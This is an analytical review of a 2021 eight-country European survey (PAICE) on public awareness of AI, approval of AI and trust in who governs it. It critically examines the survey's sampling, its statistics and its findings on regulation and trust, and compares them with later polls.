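# Teresa Scantamburlo's survey of European trust in AI and support for regulation

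## Who was surveyed, and what were they asked?

In June 2021, a group of European researchers asked 4,006 people in eight countries what they knew about artificial intelligence, how much they approved of it, and which institutions and rules would give them confidence in it. About half rated their own knowledge as low, but almost two thirds approved of AI, and three quarters thought national laws on it were important. The study's first author, Teresa Scantamburlo, is a researcher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice who studies the ethics of using software to make or prepare decisions about people.

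The survey grew out of AI4EU, a project that the European Union funded through its Horizon 2020 research programme. A working group in the project's Observatory on Society and AI set out to learn what the public thought of AI. *A European Survey on AI and Ethics* (Barrué, Cortés and colleagues, 2021), the slides of a first presentation, lists six members of the group, from institutions in Venice, Padua, Barcelona and Cork. They had met once or twice a month since November 2020, and their backgrounds included computer science, engineering, philosophy and psychology. All six co-wrote the later article, with Veronica Distefano of the University of Salento as the seventh author.

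The group first read earlier surveys, including one for Britain's Royal Society and one from Australia, and concluded that there was still no European-level survey on AI and its social impact. *A Survey on AI and Ethics*, a short summary of the first results by Barrué, Cortés and colleagues, reports this conclusion. It was a little too strong, because the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion poll, had covered AI in 2019 and found a majority in favour of public intervention. The new questionnaire, "Perceptions on AI by the Citizens of Europe" (PAICE), dealt only with AI. The same people answered questions about knowledge, approval and trust, so that researchers could relate the answers to one another.

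Fieldwork ran from 1 to 15 June 2021, starting about six weeks after the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April. The group presented its first results in Venice on 2 and 3 September 2021. Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues posted a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, in August 2023 and published the final article under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the fieldwork and the preprint, so no respondent had used it when they answered.

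### The panel and the questionnaire

Marketing Problem Solving (MPS), an Italian market research agency, collected the answers online. It e-mailed members of a panel of people who had already volunteered to give their opinions, and surveyed about 500 people aged 18 to 75 in each of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. The survey took 20 minutes on average. MPS kept recruiting until it had filled its quotas for gender, age group and area of residence. It excluded people who answered too fast or contradicted themselves, for instance by claiming to be retired and under 35.

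The sample was balanced on the traits the quotas covered. Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed the same data in *European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies*, count 1,976 women and 2,019 men. There were 1,107 people under 35, 1,578 aged 35 to 54, and 1,321 aged 55 or over. A quarter of respondents lived in places with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants.

All respondents first read a definition of AI as computer systems that perform "tasks that usually require intelligence", such as planning, learning or making decisions, and that pursue goals set by humans with few explicit instructions. In the accepted version of *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*, Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues defend this wording as simple enough for a broad audience. The definition is broad enough to cover both a search engine and a self-driving car, so two respondents who gave the same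 answer about "AI" may have had quite different systems in mind.

The PAICE questionnaire has 14 core items in three dimensions. Awareness covers what people think they know about AI, attitude covers how far they approve of it, and trust covers which actors and measures would give them confidence. Most items use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, here from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Dimension | Item | Subject | Answer format |
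|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Q1 | Own competence on AI and its impact on society | 1 to 5 |
| | Q3 | Impact of AI on daily life | 1 to 5 |
| | Q4 | Whether the respondent has heard of three EU initiatives | Yes or no |
| | Q5 | How often the respondent notices dealing with AI | 1 to 5, or "I don't know" |
| | Q6 | Which products on a list may contain AI | Several choices |
| | Q7 | How much each of ten sectors uses AI | 1 to 5 |
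| Attitude | Q2 | Approval of AI in general | 1 to 5 |
| | Q8 | Approval of AI in each of the ten sectors | 1 to 5 |
| | Q9 | Comfort with AI that screens job applicants | 1 to 5 |
| | Q10 | Comfort with a smart electricity meter that uses AI | 1 to 5 |
| Trust | Q11 | The three most important of seven ethical requirements | Ranking |
| | Q12 | Importance of six policy measures | 1 to 5 |
| | Q13 | Importance of education for trust in AI | 1 to 5 |
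| | Q14 | Trust in six kinds of actor | 1 to 5 |

The three initiatives in Q4 are the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's privacy law), the AI Act proposal, and the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The seven requirements in Q11 come from those guidelines. Besides the core items, Scantamburlo's team asked respondents seven questions about themselves, offered a free course on AI to see who would be interested, and repeated Q3 at the end.

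The questionnaire asked respondents at the start and again at the end whether they saw an impact of AI on their daily lives. The first time 53.4% did, and the second time 62.2% did. Scantamburlo and colleagues consider it a strength of the questionnaire that it makes people reflect. But 20 minutes of questions about AI therefore shifted opinions by about nine points, and respondents reached the items on trust only after most of those questions, including the two scenarios on hiring and electricity.

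Most published results from PAICE are top-two shares, the percentage of respondents who chose 4 or 5. In Q1, on self-rated competence, 4.6% chose "expert" and 16.3% "advanced", for a top-two share of 20.9%. Another 29.6% chose "intermediate", 31.9% "basic" and 17.6% "almost none". The article describes the last two groups, 49.5% of the sample, as having low or no knowledge, though nearly two thirds of them claimed basic knowledge. Top-two shares are easy to read, but they leave out the people who chose the middle option, between a fifth and a third of respondents on most items.

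### What the sample can bear

In their 2023 preprint, Scantamburlo and colleagues described a "random stratified sample" with simple random sampling inside each country. In the accepted version they called it a "quota sample", which better describes what MPS did. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can calculate a margin of error. It would be about 1.5 percentage points either way for 4,006 people, and about 4.4 for the 500 in one country. The same calculation isn't reliable for a quota sample of volunteers, which matches the population on the traits that have quotas but may differ from it on any other.

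Respondents were more educated than Europeans overall. Some 40% had a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. The article compares this with the 31% of Europeans who have tertiary education, but that figure also includes vocational and trade schools, so the true gap is wider than nine points. Scantamburlo and colleagues attribute the gap to the online method. They also found that awareness, approval and trust all rise with education, so the sample will tend to make Europeans look somewhat better informed, more approving and more trusting than they were.

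Digital skills raise a similar doubt. In Italy, 79.8% of respondents rated their own skills as intermediate or better, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found in the same year that only 46% of people in Italy had at least basic skills. The two measures differ, and the Italian respondents may have overrated their skills. They may also have been unusually comfortable online, as one would expect of people who answer web surveys.

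Each of the eight countries supplied an eighth of the sample, regardless of population. Germany had about 83 million inhabitants in 2021 and Sweden about 10 million, but German and Swedish answers count equally in the pooled results. Pooled figures are therefore averages across the eight countries, and they would not give the share of Europeans who hold a view even if the panel were perfect.

The effect of weighting the eight countries by population can be estimated for Q1, where the pooled share with low self-rated knowledge was 49.5%. Germany was at 66% and the Netherlands at 63%, so the other six countries must have averaged 44.5%. With weighting, Germany would count for about 24% of the total instead of 12.5%, and the Netherlands for about 5%. If the other six were all at their average, the weighted result would be roughly 51%, a small change. The effect on the broad pattern of approval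 and trust is probably small too, because the four more sceptical countries (France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden) have about 52% of the eight countries' population and made up half of the sample. Results for single items could change more, especially where France and Romania are at opposite ends, since France has more than three times as many people.

The 2021 summary called each national sample "representative". The accepted version is more cautious and lists several limitations. The eight countries may not represent the whole EU, although they hold about three quarters of its population. An online survey excludes people without internet access and may over-represent the educated and the better off, so the authors suggest paper questionnaires for people less familiar with digital technology. PAICE also recorded what people believed they knew, without testing their knowledge. The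 authors reasonably argue that perceived knowledge affects behaviour even when it is wrong, for instance when somebody decides whether to take a course.

All this makes the survey better suited to measuring large differences than small ones. Gaps of one or two points mean very little, but the make-up of a panel can't easily explain a 30-point gap between two actors on the same list.

### Does PAICE measure trust in AI?

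The researchers had used their own judgement to sort the questions into awareness, attitude and trust, and they used factor analysis to check whether the answers fell into the same groups. If people who give high scores on one question also tend to give high scores on certain others, a common leaning, or factor, may explain the correlation. Exploratory factor analysis estimates the number of such factors and gives each question a loading, which measures how closely the answers to it follow a factor. Confirmatory factor analysis then tests the pattern on respondents who were left out of the first step.

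Scantamburlo and colleagues used 2,450 respondents for the first step of the validation and 1,051 for the second. They left out roughly 500 others who had answered "I don't know" when asked how often they notice dealing with AI. These people were presumably among the least familiar with AI, so the validation is least informative about that group.

The analysis produced three factors, which together accounted for 62% of the variance, the differences between people's answers. Items with loadings below 0.50 dropped out. Awareness kept seven of the ten sectors in Q7, and attitude kept six of the ten in Q8. The confirmatory test gave a good fit. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items moves together, was above 0.8, the authors' threshold. For k items with an average correlation r between them, the standardised form of alpha is

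α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

so a high alpha can come from strong correlations or merely from many items.

The trust factor kept only three items, all from Q14, on trust in the European Union, in consumer associations and similar bodies, and in social media companies. The other three actors were dropped (universities, which were the most trusted of the six, national governments and technology companies), as were all six policy measures and the item on education. With three items, an alpha of 0.8 requires an average correlation of about 0.57. If this factor meets the 0.8 threshold on its own (the article reports no separate value), people who trusted the EU also tended to trust social media companies, although far fewer people trusted social media companies. That looks like a general readiness to trust institutions, which may have little to do with AI.

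In Q14, respondents said how much they trust each actor "in ensuring that AI is in the best interest of the public". Someone could trust the EU to do this because they distrust the technology. No item in the trust dimension measures whether people would rely on an AI system's output. "Trust in AI" is therefore a misleading name for the validated score, and "trust in three institutions to keep AI in the public interest" would be more accurate. The answers on laws, education and each of the six actors are still informative when read as separate opinions.

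A second analysis, which Scantamburlo co-wrote, found a different factor structure. *Addressing Digital and AI Skills Gaps in European Living Areas* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) used all 4,006 respondents and found four factors, two of which concerned trust. "Trust in entities" kept all six actors, with an alpha of 0.88, and "trust in solutions" kept all six policy measures, with an alpha of 0.9. This division makes more sense of the questions, since wanting a law is different from trusting a government. However, the 2025 article by Pham and colleagues uses a misleading label for the first factor, trust in "governmental entities", though it includes universities and social media companies.

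Some of the published statistics need explaining. The accepted version first gives the correlation between attitude and trust as 0.37, the weakest of any two factors, and a few paragraphs later as 0.58, the strongest, without explaining the change. The reported share of variance is also the same in the three-factor and four-factor analyses, as is the value of one of the main measures of fit, 0.011. These matches would be unlikely, since one model has 16 items and the other 32. The data are public, so anyone who wants to build on the trust scale can rerun the analysis, and probably should.

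Scantamburlo and colleagues had planned to extend the survey to more countries, and they put the full English questionnaire online for others to use in EU-Survey's *Supplementary material of an European survey on Artificial Intelligence*. At least one outside team has used it. Anton, Zuberogoitia and Egaña (2025) gave PAICE to first-year students at the Faculty of Humanities and Education Sciences of Mondragon University in Spain. Because the students all came from one faculty, their answers cannot update the 2021 figures for eight countries.

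## Whom did Europeans trust with AI, and what rules did they want?

In June 2021, two thirds of the respondents trusted universities to make sure AI serves the public interest. About half trusted technology companies, the EU or their own government to do so, and only a third trusted social media companies. Respondents agreed more about safeguards, with at least 64% rating each of six proposed measures, from laws to codes of conduct, as important.

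### Trust in six kinds of actor

In Q14, respondents could rate their trust in each of six actors as "a lot", "somewhat", "so and so", "not so much" or "not at all". The table adds up the answer shares from the accepted version of Scantamburlo and colleagues' article.

| Actor | Trust a lot or somewhat | So and so | Trust not so much or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | 67.0% | 22.7% | 10.3% |
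| Tech companies developing AI products | 54.6% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| Consumer associations, trade unions and civil society organisations | 53.0% | 32.3% | 14.7% |
| European Union, including the Commission and Parliament | 52.9% | 30.3% | 16.8% |
| National governments and public authorities | 47.7% | 32.0% | 20.3% |
| Social media companies | 35.1% | 31.6% | 33.3% |

Few respondents distrusted any actor except social media companies. Less than half the sample trusted national governments, but only a fifth distrusted them, and the rest chose the middle option. The 19.5-point gap between the two kinds of company presumably reflects what respondents associated with each label, because the categories themselves overlap. Facebook, for example, was a large developer of AI in 2021.

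The survey's authors have given different accounts of whether people trusted technology companies more than public institutions. In the September 2021 summary, Barrué and colleagues called it surprising that people trusted these companies more than national governments and the EU. Two months later, *Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021), written for the AI4EU project, described it as surprising that people trusted all three about equally, at around 54%. The journal article does not discuss the comparison.

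Each account is right about one of the two institutions. National governments were 6.9 points behind technology companies, which is too much to put down to chance in a sample of this size, although members of an online panel may think better of technology companies than other people do. The EU was only 1.7 points behind. Since the same people rated both actors, the margin of error for that gap in a random sample would be

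1.96 · √[(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)) / n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, each q is 1 − p, n is the number of respondents, and ρ is the correlation between trusting one actor and trusting the other. With 4,006 respondents, the margin is 2.2 points if the answers are unrelated and 1.7 points if ρ is 0.4. So the gap would be borderline even in a random sample, and PAICE used a quota sample of volunteers.

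The ranking also depends on how trust is measured. Consumer associations (3.6) rank ahead of technology companies (3.4) and the EU (3.1) when the share who trust an actor is divided by the share who distrust it. Barrué and colleagues used this ratio in their Venice slides and put all three in the same band. It is safest to treat the three as equally trusted.

Differences between countries were much larger. Trust in universities ranged from 77% in Romania to 55% in France, and trust in social media companies from 47% in Italy to 26% in the Netherlands. Trust in social media companies also varied widely with age, from 46% among respondents under 35 to 24% among those aged 55 or over. The overall figure implies that about 37% of those aged 35 to 54 trusted them.

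### Six measures to increase trust

In Q12, respondents rated the importance of six measures "to increase your trust in AI".

| Measure | Very important | Important or very important | Of little or no importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear information from the provider on purpose, limits and data use | 38.3% | 76.5% | 5.1% |
| Laws enforced by a national authority | 38.9% | 76.0% | 6.3% |
| Independent experts who monitor AI and inform citizens | 37.8% | 75.3% | 5.5% |
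| Self-regulated codes of conduct or ethical guidelines | 29.8% | 70.7% | 6.9% |
| Voluntary certification by competent agencies | 27.4% | 68.2% | 7.4% |
| Diverse design teams and consultation of stakeholders | 24.6% | 64.4% | 10.4% |

Respondents rated laws, clear information from providers and independent monitoring about equally important. The three are within 1.2 percentage points of one another, whether one counts "important" and "very important" answers together or "very important" answers alone. Scantamburlo and colleagues write that the largest share of respondents considered laws important or very important, but in their figures clear information is slightly ahead on that combined count. Laws lead only in "very important" answers, by 0.6 points.

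The article's introduction also lists education among the most important measures but omits independent monitoring. In a separate item, Q13, 71.4% of respondents agreed that better education about AI would improve their trust in it. That is lower than the 75.3% for monitoring, but the scales differ, so the two can't really be ranked against each other. Agreement on education ranged from 59% in France to 83% in Spain and 85% in Romania.

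Support for laws was highest in Romania (90%) and Germany (82%) and averaged about 73% across the other six countries. Romanians were among the most enthusiastic about AI and Germans among the more sceptical, so fear of the technology is a poor explanation of why people valued laws.

The published figures on support for laws by age contain an error. Support is given as 71% among respondents under 35, 68% among those aged 35 to 54, and 81% among those aged 55 or over. Weighted by group size, these figures average 73.1%, or at most 73.6% allowing for rounding, but the reported overall figure is 76.0%. The 2023 preprint by Scantamburlo and colleagues has the same figures, so the mismatch did not arise in the revision. If the figures for the youngest and oldest groups are right, the middle one should be about 75%. Support would then rise steadily with age instead of dipping in the middle group,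 as it does in the article.

### Does this amount to support for regulation?

Respondents rated each measure separately, without having to choose between measures or accept higher prices, slower innovation or the loss of a service in return. The wording also implied that the measures would work, which gave respondents little reason to object. Under the laws in Q12, a national authority "guarantees ethical standards and social responsibility", and the certificates came from "trusted and competent agencies".

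The scale also made high scores easier to reach. Its midpoint was "moderately important", so respondents who were lukewarm about laws had to either call them important to some degree or choose one of the two lowest answers.

Voluntary measures scored nearly as high as laws, with codes of conduct 5.3 points behind and certification 7.8. Pham and colleagues found an alpha of 0.9 for the six measures, which implies an average correlation of 0.6 between them, so people who thought laws important tended to think codes of conduct important too. Much of what Q12 measured was a general wish for safeguards. Legislators could cite this in their favour, and so could companies that prefer self-regulation.

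The strongest answers show some sign of a preference for outside control. About 38% to 39% of respondents called laws and independent monitoring very important, compared with 29.8% for codes of conduct and 27.4% for certification. Gaps of 8 to 12 points between items on the same list are hard to dismiss. Clear information from providers doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since companies can offer it voluntarily or under a legal requirement.

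Q12 also measured what would increase respondents' trust, not what they thought the law should be. Someone who would never trust AI, or who already did, could rate laws as unimportant for their own trust and still vote for strict ones. In the statistical model that Pham and colleagues fitted to the data, people who approved of AI gave the six measures higher ratings (a standardised coefficient of 0.354, where 0 means no relation), so many respondents evidently both approved of AI and wanted safeguards.

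PAICE indicates that most respondents welcomed safeguards, including legal ones. It can't show how strict they wanted the rules to be, what they would have given up for them, or whether they preferred a law to an effective voluntary scheme.

### Wanting laws without trusting governments

Scantamburlo and colleagues list several "implicit contradictions" in the answers. One is that 76.0% considered laws by national authorities important, while national governments came second to last in trust, at 47.7%. They suggest the low trust may reflect wider discontent with democracy, after crises over climate, migration, the economy and Covid-19. They worry that fragile relations between citizens and institutions could undermine the EU's efforts to apply its rules.

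Distrust can also be a reason to want binding rules. Governments use AI themselves, and a law on AI can bind ministries and police forces as well as companies. Courts can enforce it against the government of the day. For its 2025 Trust Survey, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked how likely government agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, such as protecting personal information and keeping humans in charge of critical decisions. Most people were sceptical, according to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*.

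Q14 makes the contrast even less clear by combining "national governments and public authorities" in one item. A respondent who disliked the ruling parties but respected the data protection authority could not express both views.

The published percentages don't show how many people held the supposedly contradictory views of valuing laws and distrusting their government. At least 28.3% of the sample must have valued laws without saying that they trusted their government, because the share who valued laws was larger than the share who trusted the government by that amount. But many of these people may have chosen "so and so" for the government. The share who valued laws and actively distrusted the government could be anywhere from zero to 20.3%. A cross-tabulation of the public data would give the exact figure.

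Pham and colleagues report that people who trusted the six actors more also valued the six measures slightly more (0.131), after accounting for attitude, awareness and personal traits. Distrust therefore doesn't seem to have been the main source of the wish for rules in this sample. If it had been, one would expect distrustful respondents to rate the measures higher. Distrust and a wish for rules can still go together. Older respondents trusted the actors less (−0.097) and valued the measures more (0.127), though both effects are small.

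The worry about enforcement is harder to answer. Global Government Forum's *Major survey highlights Europeans’ fears over AI* (2020) reports an earlier survey of 11,500 consumers by BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, in which 56% had low trust in authorities to control AI effectively and fewer than 20% thought current laws regulated it efficiently. People with these views have good reason to want better laws, but they may also doubt that the authorities would enforce them. Answers to Q12 would not show that doubt, because the question described laws that work.

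### Later surveys on AI companies

People vs Big Tech, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, commissioned a YouGov poll about those companies and AI in France, Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and Poland. All but Ireland are PAICE countries. The group published the results on 2 December 2026. Between 52% and 72% of respondents, depending on the country, did not trust companies "like Meta, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI" to protect personal data when developing AI (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). Between 73% and 87% opposed the use of personal data to train AI without prior permission, even if people could opt out later.

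That second question concerns a current dispute. The European Commission has proposed recognising AI development as a "legitimate interest", which would let companies process personal data without explicit consent. Meta already uses this argument to justify training AI on Europeans' public posts, according to Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026).

In 2021, 16.0% of PAICE respondents distrusted technology companies, a much smaller share than in the YouGov poll. This does not necessarily mean that trust has collapsed, because part of the difference comes from PAICE's middle option, "so and so". But even if everyone who chose that option had expressed distrust instead, the PAICE share would have been 45.4%, still lower than in any country in the YouGov poll.

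The questions differ in more important ways, though. YouGov asked about personal data, and privacy and data protection was already the top choice in 2021 when PAICE respondents ranked seven ethical requirements. YouGov also named companies, listing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first. On PAICE's separate item about social media companies, 64.9% of respondents were distrustful or undecided, well within YouGov's range. The two surveys therefore can't show whether the 2026 result reflects a loss of trust since 2021 or an older distrust of social media companies that the new question brought out.

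### Later surveys on regulation

Two later surveys used more demanding questions about regulation than PAICE did. The European Commission's Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, published in 2026, included the statement that AI development should be carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this places constraints on developers. About 80% agreed, according to Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe’s digital agenda*. This wording does mention a burden, but one that falls on developers. Respondents might have been less likely to agree if it had fallen on them as customers or employees.

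Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, describe a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries: seven EU members (Italy, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), Norway, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea. They date the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024 to 2025 in another, both after the release of ChatGPT and well before the debate over frontier AI in autumn 2026. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

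The closest item in PAICE is about independent experts, which 75.3% of respondents considered important. Those experts would only monitor AI and inform citizens, whereas the authority in the later survey would also regulate. In addition, the public barely knew of generative AI in 2021. The figure of around 60% for Italy is therefore not evidence that Italians' support for oversight has fallen, and the 80% in the Eurobarometer is not evidence that support for regulation has grown since 2021, when it was 76.0%.

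A majority in each survey supported public oversight of AI, in 2021, in 2024 or 2025, and again in 2026, although the questions and sets of countries differed. The PAICE result is therefore unlikely to be just a product of its wording or its panel. Measuring a trend would require putting the same questions to a comparable sample.

Sacchi and Buzzelli also varied the consequences of AI at work, which PAICE did not do. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without bringing firms extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Respondents on the left wanted stricter rules than those on the right, but the scenario shifted opinions across the whole political spectrum. How much regulation people want thus depends heavily on how they expect AI to affect employment, which Q12 did not specify.

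## Which uses of AI did they approve of, and why did countries differ?

In June 2021, 63.4% of respondents approved of AI in general, 25.8% were indifferent and 10.8% disapproved. Approval was highest for AI in law enforcement and environmental work, and lowest for AI in human resources. It varied more between countries than between sectors. Almost 80% of respondents in Romania and Spain approved of AI, but fewer than half in France did. Scantamburlo and her colleagues have tried to explain these differences by wealth and digital skills, and later by the quality of democracy, but the evidence for both explanations is weak.

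### Approval in ten sectors

In Q8, respondents rated their approval of AI in ten sectors, each illustrated with examples. The table combines the answer shares from Scantamburlo and colleagues with the examples from Pham and colleagues. The last column, from Q7, gives the share of respondents who thought the sector already used AI "a lot" or "somewhat".

| Sector | Examples shown to respondents | Approve | Disapprove | Think AI is in use |
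|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Forecasting where crime is likely and sending police there | 67.0% | 9.9% | 58.3% |
| Environment | Climate prediction, energy harvesting forecasts | 66.6% | 8.1% | 58.3% |
| Manufacturing | Demand forecasting, robotics | 63.1% | 8.8% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | Robotic harvesting, crop optimisation | 63.0% | 9.7% | 51.4% |
| Healthcare | Diagnostic support, personalised medicine | 63.0% | 11.9% | 56.6% |
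| Finance | Fraud detection, support for loan decisions | 62.0% | 11.8% | 61.8% |
| Insurance | Fraud detection, personalised risk assessment | 60.7% | 10.7% | 56.3% |
| Military | Automated weapons, cybersecurity | 57.7% | 15.7% | 67.9% |
| Transport | Self-driving vehicles | 54.4% | 16.6% | 57.1% |
| Human resources | CV screening, workforce planning | 47.3% | 21.2% | 50.1% |

Approval of AI was within about six points across seven of the ten sectors, and only the military, transport and human resources differed clearly from the rest. People who approved of AI in one sector also tended to approve of it in the others. Cronbach's alpha for the ten items is 0.93, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.57. Much of what Q8 measured was therefore a general leaning for or against AI.

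Respondents' approval of AI in a sector didn't simply match how widely they thought it was used there. More respondents thought AI was used in the military than in any other sector, but the military ranked eighth for approval. Agriculture ranked near the top for approval, although it was second to last for perceived use.

The survey's examples make some of the approval figures hard to interpret. "Military" covered both automated weapons and protecting data, and someone could easily favour one and reject the other. Scantamburlo and colleagues find the high approval for law enforcement (67.0%) "rather striking", and suggest that people see policing as a critical area where advanced technology could bring greater progress. The example may also have raised approval, because it described software that forecasts crime by area, which sounds milder than software that identifies or scores individuals.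 The figure is therefore poor evidence of support for uses such as facial recognition by the police.

### Two scenarios: a job application and an electricity meter

PAICE also described two uses of AI in more detail. In Q9, respondents imagined applying for a job with a company whose software scans and scores each CV, and the score decides who gets an interview. In Q10, they imagined a smart meter that uses AI to recommend ways of saving electricity and to pass on personalised offers from energy providers.

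Respondents were more comfortable with the meter (58.3% fairly or very comfortable, 13.8% uncomfortable) than with the CV software (44.7% comfortable, 25.9% uncomfortable). Approval of AI in human resources was similarly low in Q8, at 47.3%, so respondents were reluctant about both the sector in general and a concrete case.

The scenarios differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why people responded to them differently. The meter offered lower bills, while a rejected job applicant gets nothing, and a job matters more to most people than an electricity tariff. People may also dislike being judged by software but not mind being advised by it. That explanation fits the sector results badly, though, because loan decisions and medical diagnoses are also judgements about individuals, and finance and healthcare both scored above 60%.

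Both descriptions contained reassurances. According to the Venice slides by Barrué and colleagues, the employer said the software made hiring objective and the data were anonymised, and the energy company promised not to share personal information with third parties. Respondents were rating AI from companies that keep their promises, and would probably have been less comfortable with an ordinary employer's software that came without such assurances.

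The most comfortable country was Romania according to the slides, but Poland according to the later article by Scantamburlo and colleagues, with about 67% comfortable in both scenarios. In the slides, the Netherlands, Germany and France were among the most sceptical countries in both scenarios.

### Privacy first, the environment last

After the scenarios, respondents picked the three most important of seven requirements for an organisation that develops or uses AI (Q11). Privacy and data protection led with 30.8%. Only 5% made societal and environmental impact their first or second choice. The other options were security and accuracy, human supervision, fairness, clear communication, and management of risk and responsibility.

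The percentages for privacy and the environment probably count different things. Shares that combine first and second choices must add up to 200%. If 30.8% were privacy's combined share, the five requirements other than privacy and the environment would average 32.8%, and privacy could not rank first. The 30.8% must therefore count only first choices, so the gap between privacy and the environment is even larger than it appears.

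Two thirds of respondents approved of AI for environmental purposes, but hardly any treated AI's own impact on society and the environment as a priority, which Scantamburlo and colleagues see as a contradiction. They infer that people sense AI's benefits for the environment but don't know about its possible harms, and they recommend more public discussion of those harms.

Q11 is too weak to support this conclusion. The question referred back to the two scenarios, both of which involved personal data and mentioned anonymisation, so respondents were already thinking about privacy. Neither scenario involved a visible environmental cost, and the meter was meant to save energy. A person could know that data centres use a lot of electricity and still think privacy, accuracy and human supervision matter more when a company reads their CV. PAICE had no question on whether people knew about AI's energy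 use. An experiment by König, Wurster and Siewert, which the paper cites, is better evidence because participants had to weigh one feature against another. They were willing to pay for explainable AI but not for "green" AI.

### Was the approval poorly informed?

Although 49.5% of respondents rated their own knowledge of AI as low, 63.4% approved of it. Scantamburlo and colleagues call this "uninformed approval" and write in their impact statement that public perception of AI is "misguided" and based on a poor understanding of the technology.

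The two averages can't show whether the people who approved were the people who knew little. The share who approved and the share who rated their knowledge as low add up to 112.9%, so at least 12.9% of the sample must have belonged to both groups. Approval among those with low self-rated knowledge could have been anywhere from 26% to 100%.

Groups with less knowledge or education generally approved of AI less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ignorance was driving approval. Among respondents under 35, 32% rated their knowledge of AI as low and 70% approved of it. Among those aged 55 or over, 63% rated their knowledge as low and 58% approved. Germans and the Dutch felt least knowledgeable and were also relatively sceptical. Approval rose with education, and respondents with no digital expertise approved significantly less than everyone else. The authors report these results themselves,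 and they recommend special efforts for people with little education or few digital skills because these groups have a more negative attitude.

The oldest respondents differed mostly in lacking an opinion about AI, though, and weren't much more hostile to it. In the Venice slides, the ratio of approval to disapproval was 4.9 for the oldest group and 4.7 for those aged 35 to 54. Combined with the approval shares, these ratios imply that about 12% of the oldest group disapproved and about 30% were indifferent, compared with roughly 13% and 23% of the middle group.

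Q1 measured only self-rated knowledge, so none of this shows that supporters of AI understood it. Q6 came closest to testing knowledge, by asking which products on a list may contain AI. Only about half of respondents picked search engines, recommendation systems or navigation apps. About a third picked calculators, and 7.2% picked nothing. Actual knowledge was therefore probably modest among both supporters and sceptics. Relating each person's Q6 answers to their approval in Q2 would test the paper's claim better than comparing averages, and the public data would allow it.

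The paper also cites Eurostat's finding that only 54% of people in the EU had basic digital skills in 2021, and gives ChatGPT as an example of a system people may overrate. Neither is direct evidence for the claim, since digital skills are not the same as knowledge of AI and ChatGPT came out after the survey.

Support that rests on vague expectations may not last after a bad experience, and people who don't know where AI is used can hardly object to it. This worry is reasonable, but it applies just as much to uninformed disapproval.

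### Women and men

Unusually, women in PAICE were more likely than men to approve of AI (68% compared with 59%) and less likely to rate their knowledge as low (43% compared with 55%).

In 2026, the pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven countries in continental Europe. Men were more positive about AI than women in all nine countries, the opposite of the 2021 survey's finding. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, suggests that this is partly because women are the main victims of deepfakes and AI-fuelled harassment. If so, the gap could have reversed since 2021 as such abuse spread.

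Timing is unlikely to be the full explanation, because research from around the time of PAICE also found women more wary. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite a 2022 Italian study by Sartori and Bocca in which women were more concerned than men about every scenario. Pham and colleagues cite a 2022 German study by König in which women were less supportive of AI in public administration.

Both unusual results could come from swapped labels for women and men in the data file, or from a real difference in this panel. The published percentages are consistent with either explanation, because the two groups are almost equal in size and weighting 68% and 59% by the numbers of women and men gives about 63.5% overall whichever group has the higher figure. The same figures appear in the 2023 preprint, so a slip during revision is not the cause. The supplementary tables posted by EU-Survey break the answers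 down by gender, but tables made from the same file would repeat any error in it. Only the market research agency's original codes could show whether the labels were swapped.

The 2025 reanalysis doesn't help, since it uses the same data and its text contradicts its own table. The table links gender to attitude only in the countries classed as full democracies. In the flawed democracies, it links gender to awareness and to both kinds of trust. But in the discussion, Pham and colleagues describe the flawed democracies as having a gender difference only in attitude. Until somebody has checked the PAICE gender gap, it is not a safe basis for any conclusion about European women and men.

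### Wealth and digital skills

Scantamburlo and colleagues divide the eight countries into a group that was more positive about AI (Romania, Spain, Italy and Poland) and one that was more sceptical (France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden). Poland fits the first group imperfectly, because its respondents had a positive attitude but lower trust.

The division is less sharp than it sounds. In the Venice slides, Barrué and colleagues report a ratio of approval to disapproval above 10 in three countries, 6.4 and 6.0 in the next two, and between 2.8 and 4.1 in the last three. A line drawn between the fourth and fifth countries therefore separates two publics with nearly the same ratio.

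Scantamburlo and colleagues offer an explanation in the final article that is not in the preprint. All four sceptical countries have a higher GDP per person than any of the four positive ones, and the researchers cite a 2019 Eurobarometer survey in which people in the positive countries also considered themselves less skilled with digital technology. They hypothesise that people expect more from AI where wealth and skills are lower, because the public may see it as "an equalizing force" that makes digital tools easier to use and raises economic output.

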